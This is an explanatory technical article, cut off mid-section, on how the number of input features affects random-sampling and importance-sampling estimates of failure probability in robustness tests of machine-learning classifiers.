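# The curse of dimensionality in sampling-based robustness testing of machine-learning models

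## How random sampling measures robustness

Robustness is a trained model's ability to keep its output steady when its input changes slightly. For example, a model that diagnoses disease from medical scans should not change its diagnosis because one hospital's scanner is noisier than another's. The simplest test is to make many randomly changed copies of an input, run the model on each, and count how often the output changes for the worse. This does not require access to the model's internals, so it works on both neural networks and sets of hand-written rules.

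The curse of dimensionality refers to the difficulties that arise as the number of variables grows. If each variable can be high or low, two variables allow four combinations and thirty allow more than a billion. Even a small colour photograph has thousands of variables, so it is not obvious that a few thousand random trials could reveal much about a model with inputs of that size.

### Failure probability

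*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) sets out the test for a single prediction. It covers accidental changes, such as sensor noise, measurement error and faults in data processing, rather than changes that an attacker designs. In one example, an insurer's model turns down an applicant. If the applicant objects, the insurer would like to show that slightly different details would have led to the same decision, which is a separate question from whether the decision was right.

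The tester first describes the accidental changes by a perturbation distribution, a probability distribution over possible changes to the input. It can differ from one input to the next: a temperature sensor may be noisier in hot weather than in cold, and a percentage cannot fall below zero. A failure is a perturbed input on which the model breaks the property under test, which for Scher and Trügler means that the predicted label changes. Write q(u) for the density of the perturbation distribution at a change u, and let L(u) equal 1 if the change u causes a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

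p = ∫ L(u) q(u) du,

where the integral runs over all possible changes. It adds up the probability of every change that makes the model fail, so p is the chance that one random draw fails. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − p. Scher and Trügler call it "real-world-robustness".

Scher and Trügler's printed equation for this probability divides the integral by the total volume of the failing changes, ∫ L(u) du, which looks like a slip. The quotient is an average density, not a probability. It changes if a length is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, and it is zero whenever the failing region is infinitely large, as it is beyond a straight boundary. Their sampling procedure and the worked examples in their appendix leave the divisor out, as does the earlier definition of the same quantity by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*.

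Authors differ on what counts as a failure. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) distinguishes a changed prediction from a wrong one. The two criteria agree for any input that the model originally got right, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to every input is perfectly robust if only changed predictions count as failures. The scope of the term "probabilistic robustness" has also changed. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposed it as a property of the whole model, which had to give similar outputs for most pairs of nearby inputs. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) applies it to the region around a single input, as Scher and Trügler's definition does.

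Most robustness research studies a stronger property, worst-case robustness, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PRBench*. A model is worst-case robust if it has no failures in a stated region, however improbable. The region is usually every input within a fixed distance of the original. If a model is worst-case robust everywhere the perturbation distribution can reach, then p = 0. The converse is nearly true, but p can also be 0 when the model fails only on a set with no volume, such as a single point, because that set adds nothing to the integral.

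The two standards can favour different models. Wang and colleagues compare two hypothetical networks for medical scans. The first has no failures near 80% of its test scans but often fails under ordinary noise on the other 20%. The second withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is free of failures near far fewer scans. A hospital concerned only with scanner noise should choose the second. If someone might tamper with the scans, the choice is much less clear.

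### Plain Monte Carlo and its error

For a few very simple models one can work out the integral exactly. For the rest, Scher and Trügler estimate it in three steps:

1. Build a function that returns random changes from the perturbation distribution.
2. Draw N changes from it.
3. Run the model on each perturbed input and compute the fraction that gets a different label from the original.

This is plain Monte Carlo, and most of the judgement goes into the first step, choosing the error distribution. For continuous features, the easiest choice is a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariance matrix describes how errors in different features are correlated. For a categorical feature, a table can list the probabilities that one category changes into another. Someone who knows the application has to supply these numbers. More samples cannot make up for a bad choice, because the estimate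 would converge to the failure probability under the wrong distribution.

The rest of the error is chance, and it is easy to calculate. A teaching handout from Carnegie Mellon University gives the derivation. Each draw yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single draw has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent draws also has mean p, which makes the estimate right on average, while its variance falls to p(1 − p)/N. The typical size of a miss, the standard error, is the square root of that:

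standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N).

This never exceeds 1/(2√N). With 10,000 draws, then, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, for any model and any perturbation distribution. That is excellent if the failure probability is 30%, and useless if it is one in a million. People who study rare events therefore divide the error by p:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

Setting this relative error to 10% and solving for N gives 100(1 − p)/p, or about 100/p when p is small, so the tester has to keep sampling until about a hundred failures have turned up. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the general formula, in which N is 1 divided by the product of p and the square of the desired relative error. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) states the rule for engineers in powers of ten: estimating a failure probability near 10^−r takes about 10^(r+2)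 runs. A probability of one in a million therefore requires about 10^8 runs, which would take more than a day at a thousand runs per second and is infeasible if each run is a slow engineering simulation.

| Failure probability p | Draws for a 10% relative error | Chance that 10,000 draws show no failure | Failure-free draws that put the 95% upper bound at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | practically zero | 29 |
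| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 million | 99% | about 3 million |

When p is tiny, a test of ordinary size will most likely produce no failures. The estimate is then zero, which *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts as a substantial error because the relative error is 100%.

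Even when no draw fails, the test gives an upper bound on the failure probability p. The chance that N independent draws all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 10,000 draws without a failure, for example, p is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The last column of the table uses this rule to give the number of draws, all without failure, needed to show that p is below a given value. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million such draws, far fewer than the 100 million needed to measure a p of that size. However, these draws give no lower bound on p, which could be one in a billion or zero.

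These sampling requirements apply to a single input. Wang and colleagues found it much easier to estimate the average of p over a large dataset. A minority of fragile inputs accounts for most of that average, so large relative errors on the very robust inputs hardly matter, and one random perturbation per input was often enough. For a single input with a tiny p, some methods make failures artificially common and then correct the estimate. According to *Safe Start* (2026), the number of draws these methods need grows only with the logarithm of 1/p in favourable cases.

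### The disagreement about dimension

Neither the relative error nor the 3/N bound contains d, the number of features that the perturbation can change. If d doubles and p stays the same, the tester needs the same number of draws.

Scher and Trügler nevertheless write that their brute-force procedure is "bound to fail" when there are many features, because exploring the whole area of interest around the input would take an unfeasible number of draws. They suggest perturbing only the few combinations of features along which the data vary most, but concede that this cannot work in general. White noise, for example, moves every feature independently and would not show up in those combinations.

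Standard teaching on Monte Carlo favors random sampling in high dimensions. *Introduction to Monte Carlo methods* recommends it for high-dimensional integrals because the error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, whatever the dimension. Lecture notes from NYU compare it with a regular grid in ten dimensions. A grid with twenty points along each axis has about 10^13 points, while Monte Carlo might reach the same accuracy with a million. The notes are more guarded about the common claim that the number of points does not depend on dimension: "there is some truth to this".

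Tang (2022), in *A Note on Monte Carlo Integration in High Dimensions*, shows that the 1/√N rate holds in any dimension for the absolute error, but the relative error depends on p, which can change as features are added. Tang's example is a ball that just fits inside a cube. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc that fills 79% of its square. In ten dimensions it fills 0.25% of the cube, and in twenty about 2.5 parts in 100 million. Suppose the ball is the failing region and perturbations are drawn uniformly from the cube. By the formula above, a 10% relative error then takes 27 draws with two features, about 40,000 with ten and about 4 billion with twenty.

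The probability of failure, p, need not fall as the number of features grows. For example, if a model has a flat decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) and every feature receives independent Gaussian noise of the same strength, only movement towards the boundary can cause a failure. If the boundary lies one standard deviation away, p is 16% whether the model has two features or two million. Tang concludes that the number of draws needed can grow arbitrarily fast or arbitrarily slowly with dimension, depending on how p changes.

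### Probability, existence and location

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the tester wants to know. Zhao distinguishes estimating the probability of a failure from asking whether one exists, how far from the input the nearest one lies, and which one is worst. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) similarly separates finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure in vehicles and other software-controlled machines. For random sampling, three questions are enough: how probable failure is, whether any failure exists, and where the failures lie.

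Plain Monte Carlo is designed to estimate probabilities, and it can do so without exploring the input space, just as an opinion poll of a few thousand people can estimate a national vote share without sampling anyone from most towns. Scher and Trügler's objection is about exploration, but their own procedure computes a fraction, so "bound to fail" is too strong as a general statement about that procedure. Webb and colleagues have a better reason for rejecting plain sampling, because failures are extremely rare in the cases they care about.

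Random sampling can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but no number of clean draws can prove that none exists. Only formal verification, a mathematical proof covering the whole region, can do that. If the failure probability p is 10^−12, ten million random draws have about one chance in 100,000 of hitting a failure, yet an attacker who can tell which changes to the input bring it closer to failure might find one quickly. Zhao therefore associates worst-case measures with security, and probabilities with reliability in settings where nobody is trying to break the model.

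Having more features directly makes it harder to locate failures by random sampling. Splitting each of thirty features into a high and a low half divides the space into about 1.07 billion cells, and ten thousand draws can visit at most ten thousand of them. The failing draws still show where failures are common under the perturbation distribution, and with p = 1% there would be about a hundred of them. They would probably miss a region containing one in a thousand of the failures, although missing it would barely change the estimate of p.

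### Why the nearest failure does not determine p

Scher and Trügler use two-dimensional pictures to argue against the popular shortcut of measuring robustness by the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An adversarial example is a failing input found by deliberate search near a correctly handled one. In two dimensions, the input is a dot, each axis is a feature, and the decision boundary is a line. A cloud of perturbed inputs surrounds the dot, dense in the middle and thin at the edges, and p is the share of the cloud on the other side of the line from the dot.

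In one illustration, a dot is close to the decision boundary, but the boundary bends away so sharply that only a narrow range of directions leads to a failure. Another dot is farther away, but the boundary curls around it, so failures lie in many directions. The same share of the random samples around each dot falls across the boundary, though a score based on distance to the boundary would rate the second dot as safer.

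Their appendix contains a case simple enough to put numbers on. A rule gives label 1 only if both features exceed their thresholds, which makes the boundary a right-angled corner. Let the noise in each feature be Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and consider three inputs that all lie exactly 1 unit from the boundary:

- An input that clears one threshold by 1 unit and the other by a wide margin fails with probability 16%.
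- An input that clears both thresholds by 1 unit fails with probability 29%, because a drop in either feature is enough.
- An input outside the corner, facing its tip diagonally, fails with probability 6%, because both features have to rise together.

The noise density at the nearest boundary point is also the same in all three cases, so weighting the distance by that density does not fix the score. The shape of the noise cloud also affects p. With a straight boundary 1 unit away, halving the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the boundary cuts p from 16% to 2.3%, although the nearest failure stays the same distance away.

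Extra features can widen the gap. Suppose the rule has ten features, each with its own threshold, and the input is 1 unit above every threshold. The nearest failure is still 1 unit away and the noise in each feature is unchanged, but p is now 82%.

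## Theorems on why samples miss failures as features are added

Extra features can weaken a random test in two ways. They enlarge the space, so a fixed number of draws leaves more of it unsampled, and they can make failures rarer, so fewer draws find one. Either effect can occur without the other. The theorems on both are narrower than the phrase "curse of dimensionality" suggests.

### Grids and covering numbers

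The most thorough test is a grid, which tries every combination of chosen feature values. With ten values per feature, a model with d features needs 10^d runs. At a thousand runs per second, the grid takes ten seconds for four features and about 3 × 10^21 years for thirty-two.

Arranging the test points more cleverly reduces the number needed by less than one might hope. The covering number of a region, for a chosen distance t, is the smallest number of points that leaves no part of the region farther than t from all of them. It is also the smallest number of test points that can guarantee finding any failure that fills a ball of radius t centred in the region. If every part of the region is within t of a test point, at least one test point lies inside the failing ball. Otherwise, some spot is farther than t from every test point, and the tests miss a failing ball centred there.

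Comparing volumes gives a lower limit on the covering number. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, so covering a ball of radius R takes at least (R/t)^d balls of radius t. With t equal to half of R, that is 2^d:

- 16 points for 4 features
- about 4 billion for 32 features
- about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image
- about 10^925 for the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour photograph

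Random sampling needs even more points than the best cover, because draws often land in regions already sampled. Splitting each of ten features into two equally likely halves makes 1,024 cells, and it takes about 7,700 random draws on average to put at least one point in every cell.

Covering is hard even when the model is very simple. A ridge function depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum of the features, so it varies in only one direction. In *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube suffers from the curse*, Doerr and Mayer (2019) showed that the number of evaluations needed to reconstruct such a function everywhere in a cube suffers from the curse of dimensionality. They also cite earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, in which extra conditions on the function make the task almost as easy as a one-variable problem. Knowing that only one direction matters therefore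 helps little without a way to find that direction. Plain Monte Carlo can still estimate p for a ridge function without finding it.

### Stratified and Latin hypercube designs

A tester who only wants to estimate p may still be able to reduce the error by spreading the points more evenly than random sampling does. *Stratified Monte Carlo simulation of Markov chains* (2016) describes a simple form of stratified sampling, which cuts each axis into n slices and places one random point in each of the n^d cells. Only cells that the failure boundary crosses add error, because in any other cell every possible point gives the same result. In two dimensions, 10,000 points give n = 100, and a smooth boundary crosses only a few hundred of the 10,000 cells.

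This advantage disappears quickly as d grows. Splitting every feature takes at least 2^d cells, each with its own point. A slanted boundary through the middle of the cube then cuts nearly every cell, and the variance is only about half that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of points. With 10,000 runs, a tester could split 13 features in half and would have to sample the others without splitting them.

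Latin hypercube sampling avoids the exponential number of cells by stratifying each feature separately. Boschini and Gerosa (2026), in *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, describe an efficient construction:

1. Divide the range of each feature into N equally likely slices, where N is the number of points wanted.
2. Draw one random value from every slice of every feature, which gives d lists of N values.
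3. Shuffle each list independently.
4. Combine the first entries of all the lists into the first point, the second entries into the second point, and so on.

Each slice of each feature then contains exactly one point, and N can be any number, however many features there are. But the design is even only along each feature separately. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) warns that combining well-spread one-dimensional samples does not guarantee even coverage of the full space.

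At worst, Latin hypercube sampling gives an estimate with slightly higher variance than plain Monte Carlo. If σ² is the variance of one draw and N is the number of points, Boschini and Gerosa give σ²/(N − 1) as the upper limit on the variance of a Latin hypercube estimate, against σ²/N for plain Monte Carlo. The ratio is at most N/(N − 1), so with 10,000 points the variance can be at most about 0.01% higher.

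A sample of two points can reach this limit. Suppose a model fails when two features are both high or both low, which happens half the time. A Latin hypercube sample of two points puts them in diagonally opposite quarters, so either both fail or neither does. The estimate is always 0 or 1, with variance 1/4, while two independent draws would give 1/8. The chance of seeing no failure is 50%, compared with 25% for independent draws. This matters for the rule that N draws without a failure bound p below about 3/N, because that rule assumes independent draws.

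How much Latin hypercube sampling helps depends on whether the features act separately. One can write any function of the features as a constant plus a part for each feature, a part for each pair, and so on, so that the variances of the parts add up to σ². For large N, Latin hypercube sampling removes the variance of the single-feature parts and leaves the rest. *The generalization of Latin hypercube sampling* (2015) credits this result to Stein and describes it as filtering out the additive components.

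This makes the design much less useful for failure tests when failures are rare. For a flat boundary that gives equal weight to a large number of features, each with independent Gaussian noise, the single-feature parts account for 44% of the variance when the failure probability p is 16%, so removing them helps. They account for about 1.5% when p is 0.13%, and only 0.06% when p is 3 in 100,000. A rare failure of this kind requires many features to move together, so no single feature predicts it. If one feature alone decided the outcome, all of the variance would be additive and the design would remove nearly all of it, however small p was.

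Boschini and Gerosa found the same weakness in a real problem. They estimated what fraction of merging black holes gravitational-wave detectors would pick up, an average over 15 parameters. Single parameters accounted for only 1.7% of the variance, pairs for another 12.4%, and combinations of three or more for the remaining 85.9%. They ran each sampling design 200 times with 994,009 points per run. The Latin hypercube's variance was 0.96 times that of plain Monte Carlo. The ratio was 0.89 for a version that also balances every pair of features, using orthogonal arrays. Neither difference was statistically significant, as the experiment could resolve only reductions of more than about 20%, but both ratios are close to the 0.98 and 0.86 predicted from the variance decomposition.

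They still recommend the orthogonal-array version because building the design takes almost no computation compared with running the simulations. This advice is harder to follow with many features, because their construction needs N to be the square of a prime that is at least d − 1. For 3,072 features, that means about 9.5 million runs. The tester also has to choose N beforehand, because adding points later generally spoils the balance.

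### Quasi-random points

Quasi-random points come from a deterministic rule designed to fill space evenly. The usual measure of their unevenness is the star discrepancy. Take any box inside the unit cube that has one corner at the origin and sides along the axes, and compare its volume with the share of the points that it contains. The star discrepancy is the largest gap over all such boxes. The Koksma-Hlawka inequality uses it to limit the error in the average of a function f:

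error ≤ (star discrepancy of the points) × (variation of f).

The variation here is the Hardy-Krause variation, which measures how much f rises and falls across the cube and its faces. According to *Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause* (2024), the inequality is sharp, meaning that for every set of points, the two sides are equal for some function.

*Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2019) cites constructions of N points in d dimensions whose star discrepancy shrinks in proportion to (log N)^(d−1)/N. For sequences that a tester can extend one point at a time, the usual rate is (log N)^d/N. Both rates eventually beat the 1/√N of plain Monte Carlo, because √N outgrows any power of log N. Ignoring constants, (log N)^d/N falls below 1/√N only beyond about 2 × 10^11 points when d is 4, and beyond about 10^165 points when d is 32. (With d − 1 in the exponent, the second figure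 is 10^159.) At a million points and 32 features, (log N)^d/N is about 3 × 10^30, which is useless as a limit on the error in a proportion, since that error can't exceed 1. Quasi-random points may still do well at that size, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The Koksma-Hlawka inequality does not apply to most failure tests, because it requires the function being averaged to have finite Hardy-Krause variation. Here that function is 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise, so it jumps at the failure boundary. Brandolini, Colzani and colleagues (2011) point out in *On Koksma-Hlawka inequality* that when the failing region is a convex polyhedron, the variation is finite only if the polyhedron is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

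In two dimensions, one computes the variation by laying a grid over the square and, for each cell, adding the values of f at one pair of opposite corners and subtracting the values at the other pair. If the boundary runs parallel to an axis, the four values cancel in each cell it crosses. If it runs diagonally, a grid with n cells along each side has at least n cells where they do not cancel, so the total grows without limit as the grid gets finer. Tilting a box very slightly is enough to cause this. *Functions of bounded variation, signed measures, and a general Koksma-Hlawka inequality* (Aistleitner and Dick, 2014) describes the inequality as extremely sensitive for this reason.

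Brandolini and colleagues offer two replacements. The first uses point sets that work for all convex failing regions at once, with an error that shrinks like N^(−2/(d+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With more than three features, this is slower than plain Monte Carlo, and at d = 32 the exponent is only about −0.06. The second applies when the failing region is a polyhedron known in advance. Some point sets then achieve an error of about (log N)^d/N, but constructing them requires the directions of the polyhedron's faces, which someone testing a black-box model does not have.

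Randomising the quasi-random points is safer. In a scrambled net, each point is uniformly distributed, while the whole set stays evenly spread. Hoyt and Owen report that, for any function, the variance is then at most a constant multiple of the plain Monte Carlo variance. They also cite He and Wang's result that, for functions with jumps, the variance shrinks like N^(−1−1/(2d−1)), apart from logarithms. The exponent is −1.33 in two dimensions, a real improvement on the −1 of plain sampling, but only −1.016 at d = 32.

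### When low effective dimension helps

Evenly spread samples often do better than their worst-case bounds in practice, because many functions of a hundred variables are close to sums of functions of one or two. Hoyt and Owen list three conditions for this: the points must be very even in their low-dimensional projections, the function must be nearly a sum of low-dimensional parts, and those parts must be regular enough.

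A failure test can meet these conditions if few features matter. If only 2 of 32 features decide whether the model fails, the dimension in He and Wang's rate is 2 instead of 32. With a million points, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the variance would then be 100 times lower than plain Monte Carlo's instead of 1.2 times lower.

It is less obvious what happens when a failure depends on a single direction that mixes many features. The effective dimension, meaning the number of directions in input space that in fact decide whether a failure occurs, is then one. But a design that is even along the feature axes need not be even along a slanted direction. Hoyt and Owen capture the difference with the mean dimension, the average number of features involved in the parts of the function, weighted by each part's share of the variance:

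mean dimension = Σ |u| σ_u² / σ²,

where the sum runs over all sets u of features, |u| is the number of features in the set, and σ_u² is the variance of the part that belongs to it.

"Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions" proves that if a function changes smoothly along one direction, its mean dimension stays below a fixed limit however many features there are. If the function jumps, its mean dimension can grow in proportion to √d. The function that marks each input as a pass or a failure jumps in this way at a flat failure boundary. If the boundary weighs all features equally and p is 16%, the mean dimension is about 6 with 32 features and about 57 with 3,072. Quasi-random points might therefore work very well for averaging the model's smooth confidence score but much less well for estimating p.

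Preintegration is a partial remedy that averages out one feature exactly and samples only the others. This smooths the jump. In one of Hoyt and Owen's examples, where a single feature keeps a substantial weight as others are added, preintegration reduces the mean dimension from order √d to a constant. They also show that it can make matters worse, for a boundary whose weight is spread thinly over all the features.

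### Length and direction in high dimension

No arrangement of sample points will help if the failing region is too small for any feasible number of them to hit. Whether extra features shrink the region depends on two facts about random vectors, both examples of concentration of measure.

If each of d features receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the squared length of the perturbation is a sum of d terms that average 1. The length is therefore close to √d, and its standard deviation stays near 0.7 as d grows. With 3,072 features, nearly every perturbation has a length between 53 and 58.

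Uniform draws from a ball behave similarly. The share that falls within 99% of the radius is 0.99^d, which is 96% for 4 features, 72% for 32, 0.04% for 784 and about 4 × 10^−14 for 3,072. So with many features, a tester who samples from a ball of radius r, expecting to try perturbations of all sizes up to r, tries almost only perturbations of size close to r.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use the same geometry to criticise a standard measure of worst-case robustness, the radius of the largest failure-free ball around an input. They argue that in high dimension, nearly all of the volume in which the model behaves correctly lies outside that ball. This holds whenever the safe region is larger than the ball by a fixed proportion in every direction, and 1% is enough at 3,072 features. They propose limiting the share of failures in a region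 instead of requiring none.

In high dimension, almost all of a random step is also perpendicular to any fixed direction, such as the shortest route from the input to the failure boundary. If the step has length 1, the squares of its d components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the step typically moves about 1/√d along the fixed direction. This distance is 0.5 for 4 features, 0.18 for 32, 0.036 for 784 and 0.018 for 3,072.

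### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn these observations into a theorem. Suppose the failure boundary is flat and lies at distance e from the input, and the tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius r, where r is at least e. Then

p ≤ ½ (1 − e²/r²)^(d/2).

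To prove the bound, let F be the point on the boundary nearest to the input. The failing perturbations form a cap, the piece of the ball that the boundary cuts off. By Pythagoras, the cap's edge, where the boundary meets the ball's surface, lies at distance √(r² − e²) from F, and no point of the cap is farther away. The cap therefore fits inside half of a smaller ball with centre F and radius √(r² − e²). Since volume is proportional to radius to the power d, the cap's share of the original ball is at most ½ (√(r² − e²)/r)^d.

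If the noise reaches five times as far as the boundary, r = 5e and the bound becomes ½ × 0.96^(d/2). This is 0.46 with 4 features, 0.26 with 32, 6 × 10^−8 with 784, and 3 × 10^−28 with 3,072. With 784 features, the tester would need at least 18 million draws on average to see one failure, although the nearest failure is only a fifth of the way to the edge of the ball. With 3,072 features, the average would be more than 10^27 draws, which makes random search impractical.

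Deliberate search avoids this problem. In Sutton and colleagues' linear model, the gradient of the training loss points along the shortest route to the boundary. A searcher who has no access to gradients but can read a linear score could find that route by changing one feature at a time, which takes d + 1 runs. For d = 3,072, that is 3,073 runs, compared with more than 10^27 for random sampling.

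The theorem limits the search for failures but does not affect the absolute error of the estimated failing share, p. Huang and colleagues cite a result that Monte Carlo approximation of p can take exponentially many samples in the worst case. That can be true only for a fixed relative error, which requires exponentially many samples if p shrinks exponentially, as it does here. They also show that a statistical test of whether p is below a chosen limit remains practical for large networks.

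Real boundaries are not flat, but having many flat pieces changes little, because the chance of crossing at least one piece is at most the sum of the chances of crossing each. A failure region with 3,072 flat faces, all at distance e, would still have a failure probability below 10^−24 under this noise. Sutton and colleagues apply similar reasoning to classifiers with several classes.

Curvature matters more. The general theorem covers boundaries that are warped versions of a plane, with a limit L on how steeply the surface can rise or fall relative to the plane. Its exponential term shrinks with d only if the noise is not too large compared with the distance to the boundary, and the permitted ratio depends on L. When L is 0.1, the guarantee extends to noise of roughly ten times the distance. When L is 0.5, the limit is below twice the distance, and when L is 1 or more, the theorem adds nothing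 to the fact that noise too short to reach the boundary cannot cross it. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a strongly folded boundary could be much easier to hit at random.

So far the input has been a single point. Sutton and colleagues also let the data vary, drawing each of two classes from a ball of radius 1, with the centres 2e apart and the classifier's boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily if e is small, but in high dimension nearly all the points in a ball lie close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, by the argument about direction above. Most points are thus on the correct side, at a distance of about e. With uniform data, 10,000 features and e = 0.05, their bounds give the following:

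- The classifier is wrong on at most 2 points in a million.
- All but 2 points in a million have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1.
- A random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.1 leads to a wrong label at most 3 times in 100,000.

An ordinary model can therefore be highly accurate and appear stable under random noise, yet be vulnerable on almost every input. Sutton and colleagues found the same combination in experiments with trained image classifiers.

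### How the noise scales with the number of features

In all of these figures, r stays fixed while d grows, and this causes the collapse. With the total length of the noise fixed, each added feature leaves less noise for the others, so the typical movement towards the boundary shrinks like r/√d.

Adding a sensor does not usually make the existing ones more accurate, so the Gaussian noise in each feature keeps a fixed standard deviation s. With a flat boundary, p is then 1 − Φ(e/s) for any d, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is why p stayed at 16% in the earlier example. Setting s = r/√d, to compare this with noise of fixed total length r, gives 1 − Φ(e√d/r).

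| Features d | Uniform in a ball, r = 5e: upper bound on p | Uniform in a ball, r = 5e: p | Gaussian, typical length 5e: p | Gaussian, standard deviation e per feature: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 784 | 6 × 10^−8 | 8 × 10^−9 | 1 × 10^−8 | 0.16 |
| 3,072 | 3 × 10^−28 | 2 × 10^−29 | 7 × 10^−29 | 0.16 |

The shape of the noise hardly matters, as the close agreement between the ball and the Gaussian of similar length shows. Sutton and colleagues make the same point, noting that Gaussian noise and uniform noise in a cube both concentrate near a single length. They mention only in parentheses that this length grows like √d, but that growth undoes the theorem's conclusion. Substituting r = s√d into their bound gives ½ (1 − e²/(s²d))^(d/2), which approaches ½ exp(−e²/(2s²)) as d increases, instead of shrinking to zero. For s = e,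 the limit is 0.30. They acknowledge later in the paper that perturbations with a fixed maximum change per feature need separate care for the same reason.

The distance e can also change with d. Suppose a model fails when the average of all its features rises by 0.1, and each feature has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The noise in the average has standard deviation 1/√d, so p falls from 42% with 4 features to 29% with 32, 0.3% with 784 and about 1.5 in 100 million with 3,072. Failures become extremely rare even though the noise per feature is constant, because the distance to the boundary, 0.1√d, grows with the number of features. Something similar happens when a camera's resolution increases and the classifier depends on broad patches of brightness, if the noise in different pixels is independent. Noise that brightens the whole image would not average out.

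To make a complete claim about random tests in high dimension, one must therefore specify whether the total length of the noise or the noise per feature stays fixed as features are added. Fixed total length suits a comparison with an attacker who can move an input only a limited Euclidean distance, while fixed noise per feature suits most measurement errors. Someone who tests with noise of fixed total length could conclude that failures are practically impossible in a system where noise of fixed size per feature would cause a failure in one reading in six.

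### When the margin shrinks as well

Sutton and colleagues also construct a case in which random noise of fixed total length r finds failures in any number of dimensions d. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half, assign one class to each half and put the classifier's boundary along the cut. The failure probability averaged over the data then stays above zero however large d is, and in their simulations it was roughly constant. If they pull the two halves apart, leaving a gap of e on each side of the boundary, random failures become exponentially rare as d grows, with a probability of at most ¼ (1 − e²/r²)^(d/2).

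A typical point in the ball lies about 1/√d from the cut, and noise of length r moves it by about r/√d perpendicular to the cut. Both distances shrink at the same rate, so their ratio does not depend on d. As the number of features d grows, the failure probability approaches arctan(r)/π, which is 3% for r = 0.1, 15% for r = 0.5 and 25% for r = 1.

The lower limit printed in the theorem is larger than this, and seems to be too large by a factor of two. It approaches 1 for very long perturbations, but at most half of all perturbations can change the label, because if one moves a point across the cut, the opposite one moves it farther away. The error appears to come from dividing the volume of a cap by that of half a ball instead of a whole ball. Half the printed value is still above zero for every r, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

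## Theorems on importance sampling in high dimension

When failures are too rare for plain Monte Carlo, a tester can draw perturbations from a distribution that makes failures common and correct the count afterwards. This method is called importance sampling, and the substitute distribution is called the proposal. For the same model and the same kind of failure, one proposal can need a few hundred draws and another more than 10^50. The number of features strongly affects the second figure but may not affect the first at all.

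### The weighted estimate

As before, q is the density of the perturbation distribution and L marks the failures. Let g be the density of the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by g leaves the failure probability unchanged:

p = ∫ L(u) q(u) du = ∫ L(u) [q(u)/g(u)] g(u) du.

The second integral is an average over draws from the proposal. The tester therefore draws N changes u₁, …, u_N from g, runs the model on each, and computes

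estimate of p = (1/N) Σ L(uᵢ) w(uᵢ), with w(u) = q(u)/g(u).

The ratio w is the importance weight. If the proposal makes some change a thousand times likelier than it really is, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can reach every failure, and its relative error is

√((R − 1)/N), where R = (1/p²) ∫ L(u) q(u)²/g(u) du.

If g = q, then R = 1/p, which gives back the formula for plain Monte Carlo.

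The best possible value of R is 1, and the proposal q_F(u) = L(u) q(u)/p achieves it. This is the distribution of perturbations given that they cause a failure. Every draw from q_F fails and has weight p, so a single draw would give the answer with no error. However, Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* that the formula for this zero-variance proposal contains p, the number the tester is trying to find. The formula also requires knowing which perturbations fail. Markov chain methods, which splitting relies on, can sometimes draw from q_F without knowing p, but the weights remain unknown. In practice, the tester looks for a simple distribution that resembles q_F.

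### Widening the noise and shifting it

Suppose every feature receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. An obvious way to get more failures is to raise the variance, say to 1.5. By a formula in Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, the average squared weight for one feature is then 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The weight of a perturbation is the product of the weights of its features, so with d features the average squared weight is (1.5/√2)^d. This is 6.6 with 32 features, about 360 with 100, about 10^20 with 784 and above 10^78 with 3,072.

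The weights average 1, so an average square of 10^78 means that almost all draws have negligible weights and a few extremely rare ones have enormous weights. This happens because the proposal almost never produces a perturbation of the size being tested. With 3,072 features, the widened noise has a length between about 65 and 71, well above the 53 to 58 of the original noise.

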